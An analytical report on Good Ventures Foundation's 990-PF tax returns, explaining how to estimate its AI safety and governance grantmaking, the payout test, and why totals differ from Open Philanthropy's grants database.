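# What Good Ventures' annual 990-PF tax filings reveal about AI safety funding

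## What do the returns record, and how large is the foundation?

Good Ventures Foundation is a private grantmaking foundation in California. Its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna, a former Wall Street Journal reporter. According to InfluenceWatch's *Open Philanthropy Advisors*, the couple founded Good Ventures in 2011. The foundation gives to malaria control, farm animal welfare, biosecurity and medical research. It also funds AI safety and governance, meaning research and policy work aimed at keeping advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

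Every private foundation in the United States must file a Form 990-PF each year with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the public may inspect it. Good Ventures' returns are the obvious place for an outsider to start finding out how much it spends on AI safety, because they name each recipient and the amount paid, and an officer signs them under penalty of perjury. However, the IRS designed the form to check compliance with tax law, and it has no box for the cause a grant serves.

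Two legal bodies have used the Good Ventures name, so their filings are easy to confuse. Good Ventures Foundation has the tax number 46-1008520, and its returns begin with the year to June 2013. An older body, Good Ventures (45-2757586), filed the ordinary Form 990 instead of the 990-PF. ProPublica's *Good Ventures*, an entry in its database of non-profit tax returns, lists the older body's assets as $316m at the end of 2015 and zero by October 2018. Siviq's *Svcf*, a listing compiled from tax returns, shows that the older body, until it closed, bought management services from Silicon Valley Community Foundation. The older body's expenses in 2017 were $189m, more than twice what Good Ventures Foundation disbursed for charity in the year to June 2017. Some of that money may have gone to other bodies the couple controlled, but a total of their early giving based only on the 990-PFs will probably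 be too low.

### Who recommends, approves and pays

The foundation has no staff of its own and relies on an adviser, Open Philanthropy. The adviser grew out of GiveWell Labs, a research arm that the charity evaluator GiveWell launched in 2011 and ran in partnership with Tuna and Moskovitz. According to Open Philanthropy, the partnership took the name Open Philanthropy Project in 2014 while still part of GiveWell. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving.

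According to Open Philanthropy's *Governance*, employees and contractors of Open Philanthropy LLC investigate possible grants, recommend them and distribute the money. The foundation is the most common legal donor, though the company also works with other funders, such as donor-advised funds. The foundation's three directors, Tuna, Moskovitz and Divesh Makan, have formal authority over its grants.

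The directors do use that authority. *An update from Good Ventures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reported that Good Ventures had decided to stop funding a handful of sub-causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. The adviser had to work within that decision. But the couple also help oversee the adviser, since Tuna chairs the boards of Open Philanthropy LLC and its non-profit research organisation, and Moskovitz sits on both. A grant in the return is therefore good evidence of what the couple were willing to fund, but weaker evidence of who first thought of it.

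Good Ventures Foundation's Form 990-PF for the year to June 2023 lists its three directors and an assistant secretary as each working one hour a week without pay. It lists no employees. The largest contractor, Philanthropic Services Corp, received $14,374,000 for "grant administration".

The contractor table describes what the fee covers in only those two words. The company has the same Palo Alto address as the foundation and the foundation's bookkeepers. Siviq's *Philanthropic Services Corp* reports that the company also billed the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, a sister body that can pay for political advocacy, $14.5m for 2023 and $12.5m for 2024. It bills Open Philanthropy's research organisation a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Most likely, the couple's various giving bodies use the company to pay the staff who find and manage their grants. This is an inference, but it would fit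 Open Philanthropy's statement that Tuna and Moskovitz cover its operating costs, and the fee looks too large for paperwork on several hundred payments.

The foundation paid Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, $690,000 under a smaller contract for "project consulting". That year it also gave Rethink Priorities a $1.96m grant for the work of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. Only the grant appears in the grant list, so a total drawn from that list leaves out research that the foundation bought as a service.

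### What is in the form

The foundation's fiscal year runs from July to June, and the IRS prints the starting year at the top of the form, so the return headed "2022" covers July 2022 to June 2023. ProPublica labels the same return 2023, so anyone who matches the two sources by year label can be off by a year on every figure.

The first part of the form lists income and spending in parallel columns. In the year to June 2023, the foundation's grants came to $369.4m in the column that follows its accounts and $320.9m in the column for cash disbursed to charity. The accounts include grants that the foundation has promised but not yet paid. These unpaid grants rose by $46.9m over the year, which explains nearly all of the difference. $320.9m is the right figure for how much money recipients received.

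The balance sheet comes next and lists assets at market value on the last day of June. In June 2023 the foundation held $2.41bn in company stock, $2.34bn in "other" investments, $725m in government and corporate bonds, and $382m in savings and short-term cash investments. Attached schedules break down the investment lines.

The grant list fills most of the document and has two parts, "paid during the year" and "approved for future payment". Each entry gives the recipient's name and address, a code for its legal status, a purpose line of a few words and an amount. Northeastern University, for example, received $281,064 for "research on interpretability of large language models", meaning how such models work internally. The university appears again under future payments with the same purpose and amount. Counting only the first part of the list would miss half of this award, while adding both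 parts every year would count the second instalment twice, once when it was approved and again when it was paid.

Purpose lines are often less helpful than this one. The Center for AI Safety received $5.16m and $4.03m in the same year, both for "general support", and only the recipient's name connects the money with AI. Entries for scholarships to individuals frequently give no subject, and the address beside each person's name is the foundation's own.

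### How late the information arrives

An officer signed the foundation's return for the year to June 2023 on 15 May 2024. The return would normally have been due in mid-November 2023, but the foundation applied for a six-month extension, sending $15.5m in tax with its application. A grant it paid in July 2022 therefore took about 22 months to appear in a public return, and one it paid in the last week of June 2023 took more than ten.

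On the same timetable, the return for the year to June 2025 was due in May 2026. Kindora's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a profile on a website for grant seekers, appears to draw on it. The profile lists four unlabelled totals ($10.1bn, $2.6bn, $369.1m and $293.5m) for "fiscal year 2026". But its grants include money for the winter 2024–25 cohort of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, which suggests that the profile covers the year to June 2025. The largest figure is plausibly total assets at the end of that year, since the foundation began the year with net assets of $7.76bn, and income of $2.6bn less a few hundred million in spending would bring the total to about $10bn. Without labels, the figures are too uncertain to compare with those from the returns.

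### Assets and gifts

The figures below come from ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Charitable disbursements are grants paid plus the running costs that count as charitable.

| Year to June | Total assets at year end | Gifts received | Charitable disbursements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $27m | $28.6m | $0 |
| 2017 | $1.02bn | $279m | $76.6m |
| 2020 | $3.34bn | $1.02bn | $151m |
| 2022 | $4.00bn | $170m | $344m |
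| 2023 | $5.86bn | $1.91bn | $338m |
| 2024 | $7.94bn | $801m | $377m |

Over the twelve years to June 2024, the foundation received $6.14bn in gifts and disbursed $1.63bn. Gifts exceeded disbursements in every year except the one to June 2022. Much of the foundation's remaining growth presumably came from investment gains. In the year to June 2024, its net assets grew by almost $1bn more than its income minus its expenses would explain.

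AI safety grants are only part of the foundation's annual disbursements. The OECD's *Development Co‑operation Profiles* put its giving for international development alone at $203.4m in 2024.

The size of the gifts depends largely on when Moskovitz chooses to move his wealth. Private foundations, unlike most charities, must publicly name their large donors, so Schedule B, an attachment to the return, lists his contributions. In the year to June 2023 he gave $1,911,246,067. Nearly all of it, $1,907,189,117, arrived on 15 June 2023 as publicly traded securities. The only other donor listed was the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit, which gave $161,864.

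The foundation seems to have sold much of this gift within two weeks. It reported a taxable gain of $1.78bn on publicly traded securities sold during the year, about twice the value of all the stock it owned at the start of the year, so the gain could hardly have come from its old holdings. Donated shares could explain it, because a foundation uses the donor's original cost to calculate its taxable gain, and shares that Moskovitz had acquired cheaply would show a gain close to their full price. Foundations pay a 1.39% tax on net investment income, and the bill that year was $25.8m.

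### The payout test

US law requires a private foundation to pay out roughly 5% of its investment assets each year. Amounts that count towards this minimum are called qualifying distributions. Good Ventures Foundation's calculation for the year to June 2023 was as follows.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Average value of investment assets during the year | $4,477.1m |
| Less 1.5% that the rules treat as working cash | −$67.2m |
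| Asset base for the test | $4,410.0m |
| 5% of that base | $220.5m |
| Less taxes for the year | −$25.9m |
| Plus earlier grants that recipients returned | +$2.2m |
| Required payout | $196.8m |
| Qualifying distributions | $337.7m |

The qualifying distributions consisted of $320.9m in grants and $16.7m in running costs. The running costs must include nearly all of the fee to Philanthropic Services Corp, since the foundation's other professional fees were too small to add up to $16.7m.

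The foundation therefore paid out about 7.7% of its asset base, 72% more than the law required. It may carry the $140.9m surplus forward for up to five years. With $129.6m left over from the year before, this gave it a credit of $270.5m, enough to pay out nothing the next year and still comply if the requirement stayed the same. The return shows no credit from the four years before that. The surplus dates from the year to June 2022, when charitable disbursements doubled from $168m to $344m.

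The requirement rose the following year, however, because it is based on average asset values over the year. Moskovitz's gift came so late that it barely affected the average for the year to June 2023, but it counted in full the year after. The midpoint between the foundation's assets in June 2023 and June 2024 implies a minimum of roughly $340m before taxes, against disbursements of $377m. By that estimate, the margin shrank from 72% to about 10%, although the foundation was giving more than ever.

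Its founders want to go beyond the legal minimum and spend down their fortune in their lifetimes. In its review of 2024, Open Philanthropy wrote that Good Ventures was approaching the level of spending consistent with that goal. The balance sheet does not show this yet, since assets almost doubled between June 2022 and June 2024 while annual disbursements rose by a tenth. But a transfer from Moskovitz to the foundation only moves money the couple already had, and it can make the foundation look slower at giving in a year when they committed more to charity. Judging their progress would require figures for their whole fortune and for the other bodies through which they give, and a 990-PF covers only one foundation.

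## How much of the money went to AI safety and governance?

Good Ventures Foundation paid $320.9m in grants in the year to June 2023, of which between about $35m and $95m went to AI safety and governance. Working out the total requires adding up individual grants, using the recipients' names and stated purposes to identify which ones count. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the RAND Corporation, Georgetown University and the Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose largest grants are listed without any reference to AI.

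Of the 464 lines in the list of payments, 262 are for organisations and total $312.4m, and 202 are for individuals and total $8.5m. Some copies of the data omit the individuals, which is why GrantExec, a grant-search site, gives the foundation's total giving for this return as $312.4m.

### Grants that mention AI

The narrowest count includes only payments to organisations whose purpose line names AI, a type of AI system such as a language model, or a recognised branch of safety research. Apart from interpretability, the most common branch is alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. In Good Ventures Foundation's return, 44 lines meet this test and total $24.5m, or 7.6% of all grants paid.

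| Recipient | Lines | Paid | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) | 1 | $6.02m | Trends in AI and computing |
| University of California, Berkeley | 1 | $2.12m | Center for Human-Compatible AI |
| New York University | 2 | $1.97m | Alignment and truthfulness |
| Rethink Priorities | 1 | $1.96m | Epoch's work on AI |
| Center for a New American Security | 1 | $1.53m | AI policy and governance |
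| Stanford University | 3 | $1.50m | Honesty in language models, alignment, neural networks |
| AI Safety Support | 3 | $1.32m | Alignment research and training |
| Alignment Research Center | 1 | $1.25m | Alignment research |
| University of Toronto | 2 | $0.84m | Safety and alignment |
| Effective Ventures Foundation USA | 1 | $0.77m | Longview Philanthropy's AI policy work |
| Cornell University | 2 | $0.74m | AI safety, AI systems' responses |
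| Northeastern University | 2 | $0.64m | Interpretability |
| Players Philanthropy Fund | 2 | $0.56m | AI incident database, misaligned language models |
| University of Illinois | 2 | $0.46m | Safety, language benchmarks |
| Federation of American Scientists | 2 | $0.41m | Fellowships in AI and biosecurity |
| Carnegie Mellon University | 1 | $0.34m | AI research |
| 17 others | 17 | $2.05m | Various |
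| **Total** | **44** | **$24.48m** | |

The 17 smaller recipients were the Technion ($260,499), Modulo Research ($257,049), the Centre for Effective Altruism USA ($250,000), the University of Chicago ($250,000), Georgetown ($239,061 for fellowships), Purdue ($170,000), the Forecasting Research Institute ($150,000), Concordia University ($102,000), the University of British Columbia ($100,375), Brookings ($92,000), Rethink Charity ($45,344), the Center for Democracy and Technology ($27,472), Cambridge Effective Altruism ($26,203), the Carnegie Endowment ($25,907), the University of Pavia ($23,245), the University of Washington ($16,500) and the Center for Applied Rationality ($11,140).

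A keyword search will not reproduce this total. Searching the purpose lines for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" as whole words finds only 32 of the 44 lines, worth $19.6m. It misses New York University's $1.0m for work on language model alignment, for example. Searching for the letters "ai" anywhere, even inside other words, brings in unrelated grants by matching "air quality", "campaigns", and "AidData", a development research lab whose work received $250,000.

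MIT and Epoch together received $8.0m, a third of the total, to study trends in AI rather than ways of making it safe. Someone interested only in safety research could leave these grants out, which would reduce the total to $16.5m. They belong in a total that includes governance, since policymakers need to know how fast AI is changing. A few small grants, such as those for university courses on AI ethics and the philosophy of AI, fit less clearly, but they hardly affect the total.

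The test also excludes some payments that probably concern AI, including $50,532 for a workshop on "compute governance" (controlling AI through the chips it runs on) and $49,500 to the safety group FAR AI for a prize contest. Together with a study of the semiconductor industry and three technology policy fellowships, these payments total less than $0.6m.

### Large grants that do not mention AI

The narrow count leaves out most of the largest payments. Four of the five largest in the return went to Georgetown, Horizon and RAND, and a reader unfamiliar with these organisations would have no reason to connect those payments with AI.

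| Recipient | Lines | Paid | Purpose line |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Corporation | 4 | $26.67m | General support |
| Georgetown University | 1 | $17.89m | Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Horizon Institute for Public Service | 1 | $11.84m | General support |
| Center for AI Safety | 2 | $9.19m | General support |
| Redwood Research | 1 | $3.00m | Running a co-working space |
| **Total** | **9** | **$68.58m** | |

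Adding these to the narrow count gives $93.1m, or 29% of all grants paid, though some of the additions belong in the total more clearly than others.

The money for the Center for AI Safety clearly counts as AI safety funding. Redwood Research is also an AI safety organisation, but its grant paid for a shared office for people working on the "long-run future of humanity", which can include pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI. Most of the $3.0m probably counts, and the amount is too small to affect the total much.

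Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank that studies how new technologies affect national security. It works mainly on AI but also on biotechnology, and the return lists a separate $1.18m payment for a CSET project on risky biotech research. Horizon places people with technical expertise in government offices and think tanks, and its fellows also work on more than one technology. Counting both grants in full therefore overstates the AI share, though probably not by much.

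RAND's grants are the hardest to classify because it is a large research institute whose subjects range from defence to health and education. The $26.7m is labelled "general support", which, taken literally, would allow RAND to spend it on any of them. The grants were probably for separate projects that the return does not describe, since it would be odd for a funder to make several unrestricted grants to the same institute in one year, and the return lists five more RAND instalments, worth $23.8m, as approved for future payment. Some of those projects may have nothing to do with AI.

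RAND, CSET and Horizon together received $56.4m, or 61% of the wider total of $93.1m. If only half of their money went to work on AI, the wider total would fall to $64.9m.

Including them also changes what kind of work the foundation appears to support. Policy organisations and policy fellowships receive about an eighth of the money in the narrow count, where most of the rest goes to research, and nearly two-thirds in the wider count. The foundation's largest payments went to organisations that advise or staff the US government, which is why its payments to RAND and Horizon later attracted press coverage. Anyone who relied on purpose lines alone would wrongly conclude that it mainly funds technical research at universities.

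### Payments that are easy to misread

A $3.0m payment to "ARC Research Institute" for general support was almost certainly for biomedical research. The recipient's address is on Porter Road in Palo Alto, the home city of the Arc Institute, a biomedical research organisation. The Alignment Research Center is also usually abbreviated to "ARC", but the return lists it separately under its full name, with an address in Covina, California, and a purpose line about AI alignment. Counting the $3.0m as an AI grant would inflate the narrow total by 12%.

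Some lines in the return are identical but record separate payments, perhaps for two researchers or fellows on the same terms. The Federation of American Scientists appears twice with the same purpose and amount, $204,119, and Stanford and Berkeley each have a matching pair for unspecified research. The return's 464 lines add up to exactly its stated total of $320,936,992 only when both lines in every pair are counted.

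The Federation's two fellowships also cover both AI and biosecurity. The table above counts them in full, which overstates AI funding by perhaps $0.2m. The table may also understate AI funding, because eleven payments to universities, worth $4.3m in total, are described only as "lab support", "postdoctoral research" and the like. One of them, for $154,000, went to Stanford's computer science department. Any of the others could be for AI or for biology, including the largest, $2.6m to MIT for "research and lab support".

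Much larger sums went to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible and treats AI as one of several priorities. The foundation paid $49.0m to the Centre for Effective Altruism and Effective Ventures, which the return lists under four names at two main addresses, in Oxford and San Francisco. Only $1.0m of this has a purpose line that passes the narrow test, and about $5.5m was for biosecurity. The remaining $42.5m paid for offices, community building, charities such as Giving What We Can, and funds that make their own grants. This included $5.9m given jointly to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports AI safety researchers among others.

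Some of the $42.5m surely ended up paying for AI safety work, but we can't estimate how much from the return. Including all of it would raise the AI total to about $136m, but would count money for promoting charitable giving as AI safety funding. It is better to leave it out, even though the total then misses some AI safety funding.

Good Ventures' grants page labels many awards "Potential Risks from Advanced AI". Including that label in the tax return would remove much of the guesswork in identifying AI safety grants, but the label doesn't cover some obvious AI safety work. Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* records $3.4m for the MATS training programme under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", so a total based only on the AI label would leave that money out.

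### Scholarships to individuals

The foundation paid $8.5m directly to individuals, mostly for study or research. The purpose lines sort them as follows.

| Programme named in the return | Payments | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| AI Fellows | 25 | $1.71m |
| Global risk research | 30 | $1.38m |
| Long-term future scholarships | 35 | $0.98m |
| Technology policy fellowships | 11 | $0.93m |
| Century Fellowship | 4 | $0.48m |
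| Biosecurity and biological weapons | 18 | $0.31m |
| Prizes and other | 10 | $0.08m |
| No programme named | 69 | $2.62m |
| **Total** | **202** | **$8.49m** |

Only the AI Fellows programme is certain to concern AI. The largest group is payments with no programme named, and their purpose is listed only as "educational scholarship" or "research scholarship". If those payments and all the technology policy, long-term future and Century awards were for AI, the AI total for individuals would be $6.7m. The uncertainty is a few million dollars, far less than for RAND alone.

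### The range for the year to June 2023

| What the count includes | Total | Share of grants paid |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with AI in the purpose line | $24.5m | 8% |
| Plus the Center for AI Safety and the AI Fellows | $35.4m | 11% |
| Plus Redwood, and half of RAND, CSET and Horizon | $66.6m | 21% |
| Plus the other half of RAND, CSET and Horizon | $94.8m | 30% |

The second row is the best lower limit, because the recipient's name or the purpose line clearly connects every payment in it to AI. The last row is a reasonable upper limit for money the foundation gave specifically for AI, though not for everything that eventually reached the field. The true figure is probably in the upper half of the range, since AI is the main subject at CSET and a large part of Horizon's work. A more precise estimate is hard to make without knowing what RAND did with its four payments.

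### How the total has changed

In its early years the foundation was too small to spend as much on AI as it did in the year to June 2023. According to ProPublica, its charitable disbursements for all causes were $18.0m in the year to June 2016 and $28.1m over its first four years combined. The narrow AI count for the year to June 2023 is more than $18.0m, and the wide count is more than three times the four-year total. The couple's older giving organization may have paid for more AI work in those early years, but the foundation itself can't have spent more than these totals.

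Granted AI, a website for grant seekers, lists 887 grants from the foundation worth $812.7m. Its yearly totals of $150m, $341.8m and $320.9m add up to that sum, so the list appears to combine the returns for the years to June 2020, 2022 and 2023. The profile has errors elsewhere, such as reporting the foundation's total expenses as grants, but its figures for RAND match the return for the year to June 2023. It lists four grants to RAND, worth $26.7m, across all three years. All four are in the 2023 return, so RAND received nothing in the two earlier years.

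Georgetown was already a major recipient before RAND became one. It received $35.2m over the first two years, an average of $17.6m a year, and $19.3m in the year to June 2023, for a total of $54.5m. These figures cover the whole university, and a small part may have gone to work outside CSET.

For the year to June 2024, Grantable, another site for grant seekers, reports 493 grants totalling $357.5m, 11% more than the year before. It gives no total for AI.

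The newest evidence is Kindora's profile, which lists 50 large payments that seem to be from the year to June 2025. The smallest is $1.49m, so a fair comparison with the year to June 2023 should include only payments of at least that amount in both years.

| Payments of $1.49m or more | Year to June 2023 | Year to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI in the purpose line | $11.6m (4 payments) | $16.3m (8 payments) |
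| Other recipients that work on AI | $67.9m (8 payments) | $13.9m (6 payments) |
| **Total** | **$79.6m** | **$30.2m** |

The first row for the year to June 2025 includes two payments to MATS ($4.6m), two to MIT ($3.8m), and one each to Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI ($2.5m), the Cambridge group Meridian ($2.1m), Oxford's AI Governance Initiative ($1.7m) and Arcadia Impact, which supports student groups ($1.6m). The second row consists of RAND ($4.5m), the Center for Responsible Innovation ($3.0m), the Centre for the Governance of AI ($2.5m), the security company Pattern Labs ($2.3m) and Safe AI London ($1.6m). Alpenglow Group in London received a further $6.4m of general support, but its field is not clear from its name or the purpose line. CSET, Horizon and the Center for AI Safety are not on the list, so none of them seems to have received a payment of $1.49m or more.

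Payments that mention AI rose by 40%, while the wider total fell by more than 60%, so the direction of the trend depends on which payments are counted. The fall is mostly due to a handful of very large payments in the earlier year, and is weak evidence of how much the funder was committing to AI by 2025. Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research — General Support* records a two-year award of $23.6m to MATS in May 2025, but the only MATS payments in Kindora's list are for one cohort of trainees. A $2.8m grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI, which Good Ventures' website dates to June 2025, is also missing from the list, although it was large enough to appear. Either the foundation paid these grants after its year ended or the money came from another donor.

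## Why do the returns and Open Philanthropy's database give different totals?

Much of the difference arises because Open Philanthropy's grants database records the full amount of each award on its award date, while Good Ventures' return records what the foundation paid during the year. The totals also differ because other organizations pay some of the grants that Open Philanthropy recommends, the return lists some projects under a sponsor's name, and each source includes items the other omits.

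The gap can be large. Open Philanthropy committed roughly $50m to technical AI safety research in 2024. According to Kindora's list, the foundation's payments of $1.49m or more for AI work of all kinds totalled only about $30m in what seems to be the year to June 2025. Grants paid in instalments, smaller grants and grants paid by others could each explain part of the gap.

Good Ventures also publishes a grants database that anyone can download. Grants that Open Philanthropy recommends appear in both this database and Open Philanthropy's own. Open Philanthropy has called its database "almost totally redundant" with Good Ventures', so agreement between them doesn't independently confirm either.

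### Awards and payments

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, received a three-year award for work on AI policy and governance. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* dates the award to July 2022, the first month of the year ending June 2023. An earlier version of Open Philanthropy's database entry, *Center for a New American Security*, listed the same amount as the return, $4,816,710.

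| Record | Amount |
|---|---|
| Paid in the year to June 2023 | $1,533,869 |
| Approved for future payment | $3,282,841 |
| **Total in the return** | **$4,816,710** |
| Database entry, earlier version | $4,816,710 |
| Database entry after April 2024 | $5,149,398 |

The two sources are consistent about the award, but it would add $4.8m to the year's total using the database and only $1.5m using the return.

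The current CNAS entry no longer matches the return because Open Philanthropy raised the amount by $332,688 in April 2024 and kept the original award date. The discrepancy has nothing to do with the year to June 2023. If the foundation paid the extra money, it should appear in a later return. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* shows a $40,000 AI award from June 2022 that Open Philanthropy also revised in April 2024.

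For most AI grantees, timing made little difference that year. Only five awards with AI in the purpose line had instalments still to come, worth $4.4m in total, and CNAS accounted for three-quarters of that. RAND is the exception, with $23.8m still to come. Its instalments are hard to match with particular awards because all nine RAND lines, paid and promised, are for "general support". One pair, $666,667 paid and $1,333,333 promised, looks like a $2m award in three equal parts, but the others could be matched in several ways.

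The list of future payments also seems incomplete. Good Ventures Foundation's balance sheet shows $188.2m in unpaid grants at the end of June 2023, but the list adds up to $134.7m. The missing $53.5m probably consists of instalments on awards from earlier years. Another schedule in the return gives dates for nine of the listed promises, and all nine belong to grants the foundation first paid after June 2022. If this explanation is right, up to $88m of the $320.9m paid that year went to awards that the database would show in earlier years, and an instalment promised in 2021 and due in 2024 would appear in neither part of the list. The only safe method is therefore to add up actual payments year by year.

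The schedule that gives payment dates covers grants to recipients that are not public charities, whose spending the foundation has to monitor. Metaculus, a forecasting website, received half of a $5.5m award on 27 May 2022 and the other half on 5 January 2023, so the two payments appear in different returns. The schedule also lists each recipient's reported spending, which was $1.6m for Metaculus. Modulo Research, an AI safety group, received $257,049 in November 2022 and had reported no spending by the time the foundation filed. Most AI grantees are universities or public charities, so the return doesn't give payment dates or spending for them.

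### Grants that other bodies paid

Besides the foundation and donor-advised funds, Open Philanthropy names two bodies that award grants it recommends: the Open Philanthropy Action Fund and Open Philanthropy Advisors. The Action Fund is a 501(c)(4), a non-profit that can lobby more freely than a charity. Open Philanthropy Advisors is a public charity that holds money pooled from several donors.

The foundation's return lists the Action Fund as under "common control" but reports no transfers to it. The foundation also reported that it made no payments to donor-advised funds over which it or its insiders had advisory privileges, and that it did not try to influence legislation. Money that the couple gave through the Action Fund or those donor-advised funds in the year to June 2023 therefore did not pass through the foundation first. The foundation's return would show no AI lobbying grants even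 if the Action Fund had made some.

The database generally leaves out money from donors other than Good Ventures, because Open Philanthropy does not want to take undue credit for it. Grants from outside donors are therefore usually missing from both sources. A grant that Tuna and Moskovitz made through the Action Fund or a donor-advised fund may be in the database but can't be in the foundation's return, so an entry in the database doesn't prove that the foundation paid.

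Outside donors provided about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed in 2024. The pooled funds it names, the Lead Exposure Action Fund and the Abundance and Growth Fund, support other causes, so they probably account for little of the gap in AI funding.

The 15% excludes the couple's own giving through other bodies. Subtracting the foundation's payments from the total Open Philanthropy announced for 2022 or 2023 gives an estimate of all the money that bypassed the foundation that year. Averaging neighbouring returns in ProPublica's figures suggests that the foundation disbursed roughly $340m in calendar 2022 and $360m in 2023, including running costs. An announced total far above these amounts would suggest that a good deal of money went by other routes.

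However, this method exaggerates the share if the announced total counts awards in full, including money not yet paid. In the year to June 2023, the grants in the foundation's accounts, which include promises, would have differed from the cash it paid by 13% even if the foundation had funded every grant.

Another clue is that Philanthropic Services Corp billed the Action Fund about as much for 2023 as it charged the foundation in the year to June 2023. The fee suggests that the Action Fund is a substantial operation, but it is weaker evidence of how much the fund gives away. If fees rose in proportion to grants, the fund would give nearly as much as the foundation, but policy work may take more staff time per dollar.

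### Legal names and fiscal sponsors

Some projects have no charitable status and receive grants through a fiscal sponsor, a charity that holds the money for them. The return lists the sponsor as the recipient. Epoch's grant is listed under Rethink Priorities, and $500,000 for Lightcone, the team behind the online forum LessWrong, is listed under the Center for Applied Rationality. Each project's name appears only in the purpose line.

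A sponsor may also hold money for unrelated projects. The return lists seven payments to the Players Philanthropy Fund, worth $1.48m in total. Two of them, worth $563,693, were for AI, and the rest went to essay contests, a consulting network and new animal charities. Counting all seven payments as AI funding would multiply the AI total for this sponsor by about 2.6.

The returns list universities under their formal names, which are not always consistent. For example, the University of Toronto's two AI payments are far apart in the alphabetical list because one entry starts with "Governing Council" and the other with "The Governing Council".

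Similar descriptions can also lead to false matches. The $40,000 award to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was for language model alignment research led by Samuel Bowman, a professor at New York University. The return lists $1.0m to New York University for a project with almost the same description. Both may have supported the same research, but they are separate grants because the recipients and amounts differ.

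### What each source leaves out

Open Philanthropy publishes most of its grants but not all. Its page *Our Process for Publishing Grant Pages* gives three kinds of reason for withholding one: the grantee's safety, the grantee's privacy, and the risk that opponents could use the information to counter the work. Some entries appear late, either because the grantee wants to announce the grant first or because of a backlog. Similar grants sometimes share a single entry.

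The rules have changed little since the organisation changed its name. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, each of its funds now has a separate database that lists "the vast majority" of the fund's grants, usually within a few months. The organisation wrote short summaries for most grants from 2012 until mid-2025. Totalling newer grants may therefore require searching several databases, with less description to help classify each grant.

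A private foundation must name every recipient in its return, so the return will list any grant the foundation pays that Open Philanthropy has withheld from its database. But a payment with no match in the database is weak evidence that Open Philanthropy withheld the grant, since the entry may be late, grouped with others or under another name.

The return names each individual recipient but often gives no subject. Since 2023, Open Philanthropy has left most individuals' names out of its database and removed some from older entries, but it still gives the amount and focus area. A reader could sometimes match the two sources by amount to learn which scholarships were for AI, but not when an entry covers a whole group of people.

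Contracts also make the totals differ. The database includes some contracts that resemble grants, such as those for research that anyone can read. The return lists contracts as business expenses, and the foundation has to name only its five highest-paid contractors. Rethink Priorities' consulting contract was large enough for it to be named. The return also counts five other firms that received more than $50,000 each, but doesn't name them.

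The database also covers investments, according to the description that DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants* copied from it. The return's grant list would not include these. For example, the return records a $17.5m grant to Sherlock Biosciences, a diagnostics company, paid in 2019 and 2020, and separately lists the foundation's shares in the company, valued at $27.1m in June 2023. Because that figure is the shares' value on that date, it can't be compared with the price of an investment in the database.

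### Returned grants

Recipients sometimes give money back, for example when a project ends early. The foundation got back $2.2m in the year to June 2023. That is 0.7% of that year's payments, so it hardly affects the overall total, but it could offset the whole of a single grant.

The tax return reports the total refunded by grant recipients as income but does not name them, and the original payments stay in the older returns. Open Philanthropy can edit a database entry at any time, as it did for CNAS, so a partly refunded grant might be smaller in the database than in the tax return for the year it was paid.

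### The OpenAI award

Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30m in general support for OpenAI, at $10m a year for three years. Good Ventures' *OpenAI* lists the full $30m under March 2017. A chart of yearly funding based on the database would therefore show all $30m in 2017, although OpenAI was due to receive it over three years.

If the foundation paid each instalment around March, its returns for the years to June 2017, 2018 and 2019 should each include $10m. ProPublica's yearly totals do not name recipients, but they fit this schedule. In the year to June 2017, the foundation's liabilities rose from $5.0m to $30.2m, and its expenses exceeded its charitable disbursements by $27.4m. Both would be expected if it had just promised OpenAI $30m and paid the first third. A year later its liabilities had fallen to $18.5m, still enough to include the last $10m.

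The foundation is more likely to have paid the OpenAI grant than the main alternative, the older Good Ventures body, although the older body could have covered an early instalment. The older body could have afforded the whole grant, since it spent $100m in its final period, which ended in October 2018, according to ProPublica. But it had liabilities of only $0.8m at the end of 2017, when OpenAI was presumably still owed $20m, and it closed before the third instalment would have been due. The grant lists in the foundation's returns headed 2016, 2017 and 2018 would show whether it paid.

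### How to reconcile one grantee

1. Collect every database entry for the grantee, with its date, amount and length, and look for older copies of any entry that Open Philanthropy has revised. CNAS has at least four. Besides the July 2022 award, Good Ventures lists a later one of $8,324,325 over three years, and Open Philanthropy lists $116,744 for work on AI and security and $101,187 for a working group on military AI.
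2. Find the grantee's legal name and any fiscal sponsor it has used. Search the return for both, and search the purpose lines for the project's own name.
3. Add up the payments in each return from the award date until at least a year after the award was due to end. Use the list of future payments only as a check.
4. Compare the total with the database. For CNAS, $3,615,529 of the revised July 2022 award was still to come after June 2023. Later returns may mix this with the second three-year award, which has the same purpose, so it is safer to reconcile the two together. They should add up to $11.9m.
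5. If payments fall short, check for late instalments, returned money and other payers. The Action Fund files its own return. A donor-advised fund is harder to trace because the charity that hosts it reports grants without linking them to particular donors.
6. Check the grantee's own return, normally an ordinary Form 990. The public copy usually omits donors' names, so it can't confirm a grant, but it can cast doubt on one that is larger than all the contributions the grantee reported. The grantee's financial year may be different, and it may count a three-year award as income all at once. A sponsored project has no separate return, and a university's is too large to be useful.

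The best source depends on the question.

| Question | Best source |
|---|---|
| How much did the foundation pay a grantee in a given year? | The foundation's return, "paid during the year" |
| How much did Open Philanthropy commit, and when? | The database, with older copies of revised entries |
| Which cause was the grant meant to serve? | The database |
| Did the foundation pay a grant that is missing from the database? | The foundation's return |
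| How much does the grantee depend on this funder? | The foundation's payments, divided by income in the grantee's return |
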